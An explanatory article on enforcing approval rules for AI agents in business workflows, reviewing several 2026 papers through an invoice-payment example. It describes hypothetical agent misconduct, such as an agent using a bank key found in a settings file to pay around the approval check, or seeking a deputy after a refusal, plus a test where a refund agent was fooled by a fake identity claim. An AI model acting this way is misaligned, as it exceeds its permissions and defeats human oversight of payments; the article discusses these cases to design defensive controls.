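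Software can enforce both formulas with a lock on each invoice. The invoice starts locked, an approval unlocks it, and a payment locks it again. When the agent requests a payment, the harness checks the lock before executing the call. If the invoice is locked, the harness blocks the call and returns a message that the approval is missing. The harness should set the lock before it contacts the bank, or two requests that arrive together could both go through. Software that only reads the records afterwards can report a violation but cannot prevent the payment.

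Refusing an agent's tool calls can't enforce a rule that something must happen. If the rule is that the supplier eventually gets paid, no one can prove that the company has broken it while the process is still running, because the payment could still come tomorrow. The company has to add a deadline. If payment is due within 30 days, software can alert an accountant on day 25.

### A rule about people

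Companies usually also require that the person who approves a purchase is not the person who requested it. Suppose Anna requests the chairs. In one run Ben approves the invoice, and in another Anna approves it herself. Both runs consist of a request, an approval and a payment, in that order, so a formula that refers only to the types of step gives the same result for both. To check this rule, the company also has to record who took each step.

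De Giacomo and colleagues allow for this, because the properties in their formulas can describe data as well as events. For each employee *p*, the rule could be

¬(◇*request*ₚ ∧ ◇*approve*ₚ)

where ∧ means "and". In words, *p* must never both request and approve the same purchase. A company with 50 employees would need 50 copies of this formula, so in practice it is simpler for software to compare two fields in a database.

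Agents make the comparison less reliable. If Anna tells an agent to order the chairs and the system records the agent as the requester, she can approve her own purchase and the check will pass, because the two names differ. The record must therefore name the person the agent acted for. An approval by a second agent that Anna controls shouldn't count either.

### What can a company guarantee?

Sensible rules can be impossible to follow together. If Anna is the only manager who may approve furniture, nobody can approve the chairs she requested, and the supplier never gets paid. De Giacomo and colleagues provide a way to find such problems before the process starts. In their model, each agent, human or artificial, has a goal and a strategy, which determines its next action for every possible history so far. They analyse four problems:

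- **Realizability** asks whether any strategy can reach the goal within the rules, whatever else happens. For Anna's chairs, none can.
- **Synthesis** constructs such a strategy if there is one.
- **Model checking** tests whether every permitted strategy also meets a further requirement, for example that each invoice ends in either a payment or a refusal.
- **Guardrailing** compares an agent's actions so far with its permitted strategies. If none of them fits any longer, the agent has broken its limits, and the move that ruled out the last of them is the cause.

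How much anyone can guarantee depends on who makes the decisions. In the paper's main example, a travel expense claim, the traveller labels the trip as customer-facing or internal. An expense handler checks the documents for customer-facing trips, and a manager decides on internal ones. The traveller wants the money, and the handler wants to approve only well-documented claims.

When one controller makes all the decisions, it can satisfy everyone. It sends well-documented claims to the handler and the rest to the manager, and has the manager approve them. It can guarantee this result only because it also dictates the manager's decision.

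With **separate agents and stated assumptions**, each agent plans around what it expects the others to do. Suppose the traveller assumes that the manager refuses everything and that the handler returns badly documented claims for another try. The traveller can then be sure of approval only by labelling every trip as customer-facing, and only if the documents eventually become good enough. Otherwise, the handler could keep returning the claim forever.

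When the agents are separate and no assumptions are stated, each agent expects the others to pursue their own goals as well as they can. The traveller then labels trips with good documents as customer-facing and trips with poor documents as internal, whatever kind of trip they were. This breaks no rule because the process can't verify the label.

Agents that pursue their own goals often can't guarantee success, and De Giacomo and colleagues therefore distinguish two standards. A *winning* strategy reaches the goal whatever the others do. A *best-effort* strategy is one that no other strategy beats, where beating it means succeeding in every situation where it succeeds and in at least one where it fails. A winning strategy may not exist, but a best-effort one always does. Suppose the invoice agent's goal is to get the supplier paid:

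| Situation | Ask Ben only | Ask Ben, then his deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Ben approves | Paid | Paid |
| Ben is away and his deputy approves | Not paid | Paid |
| Nobody approves | Not paid | Not paid |

The second strategy is better than the first, but neither guarantees that a payment will go out. The company can guarantee that no payment goes out without an approval, because the harness can enforce this rule without anyone's cooperation.

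By the same reasoning, it is risky to give an agent a goal like "get invoices paid". If Ben refuses, asking his deputy is still the agent's best way to pursue that goal, and none of the rules so far forbids it. The company would have to add a rule that a refusal is final. It would also be wise to give the agent a different goal, such as handling each invoice according to policy.

The paper has no implementation or experiments. Its analysis can be very slow because, in the worst case, the time grows roughly as 2^(2ⁿ) with the size *n* of the rules and goals, which is over four billion for *n* = 5. De Giacomo and colleagues say that tools for a closely related problem work well in practice. Once the software has built a monitor, checking a run takes time proportional to the run's length. A bigger obstacle is their assumption that every agent sees the full history, which doesn't hold when the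 tax firm's agent works behind A2A. Companies can still use simple rules like the approval lock without solving the general problem.

### Three designs

A company that already has a workflow may want to keep it. CUGA FLO, an IBM system that Fournier and Limonad (2026), in *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM*, describe, adds agents to an existing workflow engine, the software that moves each case from one step to the next. Agents can carry out individual tasks or choose between branches. They can also intervene at hooks, which are marked connections between two steps:

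1. The engine reaches a hook and pauses.
2. A model receives the history of the case and a written policy for that hook.
3. It recommends an action, such as continuing, skipping a step, jumping to a later one, adding a step or stopping the process.
4. Software outside the model checks whether the company permits that type of action.
5. The engine carries out the action and records it.

Fournier and Limonad demonstrate this on two loan applications. One applicant has a credit score of 0.6625, above the threshold of 0.6, and gets the loan. The other scores 0.82, but a hook detects that this applicant is under a regulatory restriction and jumps to the rejection step. They report no success rate, and the restriction applies to a single applicant number, which ordinary software could check without a model.

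The permission check in step 4 is useful but coarse, because it covers types of action and not their destinations. If the furniture buyer permits jumps, the model could jump over the approval step. When the model recommends a forbidden action, the software substitutes a default. The paper's example is to continue, which would be a bad default just before a payment. If the model recommended stopping a suspicious transfer and the company hadn't permitted stopping, the money would go out. Pausing for a person to review the transfer would be safer. Fournier and Limonad also acknowledge that their system can't ensure that a model follows its written policy.

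Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, builds the restrictions into the process. In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Mui recalls a test in which an early refund agent accepted the typed words "my very valid and very verified email" from an engineer as proof of identity. In the company's newer system, Agent Graph, a process is a set of steps joined by transitions, some of which have gates. The refund step can't begin until a verification function returns success, and the model can't influence that result. Within each step, the model can still reason and choose its words freely.

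Mui recommends deciding how much subjectivity to allow in each step. Whether Ben has approved the invoice is a matter of fact, while an email about missing chairs can be worded in many ways. The idea is sound, but a gate can fail if its function checks too little. If the function only looks for the email address in the customer records, anyone who knows a customer's address can get through. Mui gives no error rates from before or after the change. The only performance figure is for speed, about 50 milliseconds for many decisions on where to send a request.

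Neither design helps much if the agent doesn't know the company's rules. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one document lets staff accept price differences below €250 from preferred suppliers, while another sends every difference on medical equipment to compliance. An agent that finds only the first document will make the wrong decision about medical equipment. The researchers, who work at SAP, propose a shared memory that splits documents into single rules, each stored with its conditions, required action and reason. People review every change. If the company lowers the limit to €100, it changes one entry and all its agents receive the new rule.

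They tested this on ten purchase requests, each run four times, with 11 rules spread over a small set of invented company documents. An agent had to create a correct purchase request or refuse one that broke the rules:

| Share of correct outcomes | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company rules | 30% | 30% |
| Search for relevant passages | 70% | 80% |
| Shared memory | 88% | 95% |

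Ordinary search missed rules that apply to everything. For example, when an employee asked for notebooks without giving a cost centre, the agent created the request. The search had missed the rule requiring a cost centre because it was in a finance policy that had little in common with the request. With shared memory, most of the remaining errors were refusals of permitted purchases, which happened because the software had recorded a rule too broadly.

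The test is small, and both models date from 2025. Kirchdorfer and colleagues also did not test the obvious alternative of giving the agent all nine documents, which they consider unrealistic for a large organisation, though a small company could well do it. Even in the best result, one outcome in twenty was wrong, because the memory gives the agent information but does not restrict its actions. It would help the agent propose the right payment for the chairs, but the company would still need a gate or lock to block a payment that nobody had approved.

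### Routes around the rule

Suppose the workflow engine holds the approval rule, and the agent can also write programs. The payment tool keeps timing out, so the agent finds a key for the bank's API in a settings file and writes a script that pays the supplier directly. The engine still shows the invoice as waiting for approval. Its rule worked as designed but had no effect on the script.

This arrangement violates **complete mediation**, the principle that a system must check every access to every object. A rule therefore holds only if every route to the action passes through the check. The principle comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which also contains the classic statement of least privilege.

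A company should check payments at a single point that every payment must pass through. One payment service would hold the bank key, and the agent's tools, its scripts, last month's saved program and the accountants would all have to use that service. Calvanese and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which staff and agents can create and pay purchase orders only through a central system that enforces approval by two people. The company is better protected if the bank itself can require a second person to release each transfer, because that check works even if someone steals the key.

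Even without the bank key, an agent that can edit the approval records can approve its own payments, and one that can edit supplier records can redirect a payment that Ben has properly approved. The payment service therefore has to protect the data it relies on as well as the key.

The company can find unexpected routes around the approval check by comparing the bank statement with the payment service's log each day. Any transfer missing from the log went around the check. This finds a bypass only after the payment has been made, so the company should also use a test system to try paying without approval by every known route.

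Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), applies much the same principle in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. He argues that companies should treat advanced models like powerful employees, who can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control without being malicious. The controls on what a model can access and do must therefore sit outside the model. Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", and warns that using one model to watch another can end in nested black boxes. It is better to enforce the approval rule with a control that an engineer can read than to rely on a second model's judgment.

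*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026), a report for The Next Web, lists seven principles from the essay. One is that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. Complete mediation applies to this brake too. Stopping the model doesn't stop a script it has already started or another agent it has called. To stop the payments, the brake must also block the payment service. Someone then has to deal with any half-finished work, such as a payment that nobody has recorded.

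### What a human approval covers

A lock can ensure that Ben clicks "approve" before the agent pays, but not that he notices a mistake. The company ordered 40 chairs and the supplier billed for 40, but only 38 arrived. The agent could truthfully tell Ben that the invoice matches the order without mentioning the missing chairs. The approval screen should therefore take the order, the delivery record and the invoice directly from the company's systems and highlight the differences.

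Each approval should also cover only one invoice, one amount and one bank account. In the formula, *approve* has no amount, so an agent could get approval for €11,400 and pay €12,000 without breaking the rule. If any of these details change, the approval should lapse.

Because frequent requests make reviewers careless, the company should choose which payments Ben sees. A rough test is that a review is worth its cost when

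*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the payment is wrong, *d* is the chance that the reviewer notices, *L* is the loss if nobody does, and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs €4 of Ben's time and he catches 80% of mistakes. If a mistake would lose the whole amount, reviewing a €12,000 payment is worthwhile when more than about one in 2,400 such payments is wrong. For a €50 payment, the figure is one in ten.

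The company can estimate *d* by occasionally adding fake invoices with known mistakes to Ben's queue, with payment blocked. If he approves most of them, the reviews offer far less protection than you would expect from the process diagram.

If only payments above €10,000 need approval, an agent or a dishonest supplier can avoid approval by splitting €12,000 into two payments of €6,000. The software should therefore apply the limit to the total for each order.

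Calvanese and colleagues suggest that agents should also hand a case to a person when they aren't confident enough to continue, and they list how to set the threshold as an open problem. Confidence is a useful extra signal, but a model may be confident about a good forgery because it is designed to look ordinary. The company should set some triggers for human review that don't depend on the model, such as a new bank account or a first payment to a supplier.

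### Who answers for a wrong payment?

After a wrong payment, the company has to work out how it happened. The simplest way is to give each request an identifier and attach it to everything that follows, including calls made by scripts and other agents. For the chairs, the record would link Anna's request to the invoice, the delivery record as it stood at the time, the versions of the model and any saved program, the approval rule then in force, Ben's approval and the bank's reference number. The versions matter because rules can change during a case. In CUGA FLO, for instance, a new policy applies immediately, even to cases already under way.

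The harness and the payment service should write this record, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. According to Constantin, Nadella wants every meaningful action to leave human-readable, tamper-proof evidence, and he wants audits that don't depend on the model under review. Agent Graph's session traces meet part of this requirement by showing which agent took each action.

The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. Calvanese and colleagues want agents to explain failures so that companies can assign responsibility. Nadella also insists on being able to read a model's reasoning, but adds that nobody yet knows how to make that reasoning consistently faithful. The company should keep the explanation as a lead to investigate and limit who can read it, because a detailed explanation can reveal confidential data.

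A good record can show who broke a rule, but not always who was at fault. If the agent paid without approval, its last action broke the rule. If it paid for 40 chairs because nobody had written a rule about deliveries, it broke no rule, and whoever designed the process is responsible.

The law is less clear about who bears the loss. Calvanese and colleagues describe a "responsibility gap", in which an error might be the fault of the software developer, the company that set the rules, the model's provider or the way several agents interacted. They treat this as a research question, and mention the EU's AI Act as a law that such systems must comply with. But the Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and consumer credit scoring, not paying suppliers, so it is unlikely to settle the matter for the furniture buyer. The NIST concept paper on agents covers their identity and access but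 doesn't address who pays for their mistakes.

The gap is mostly between the company and its vendors. The supplier's position is simpler, because a company that pays a fraudster by mistake will normally still owe the supplier for the chairs. Blaming the software is unlikely to release the company from that debt. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling was on a small claim and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it fits the ordinary expectation that a business is responsible for the tools it uses.

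Nadella agrees, writing that a model provider's assurances don't relieve companies of responsibility. That position also suits Microsoft, which sells AI systems and would prefer not to pay for its customers' losses. The furniture buyer's chance of recovering the €12,000 from a vendor depends largely on their contract, so someone should read its limits on liability before the agent gets access to the bank.
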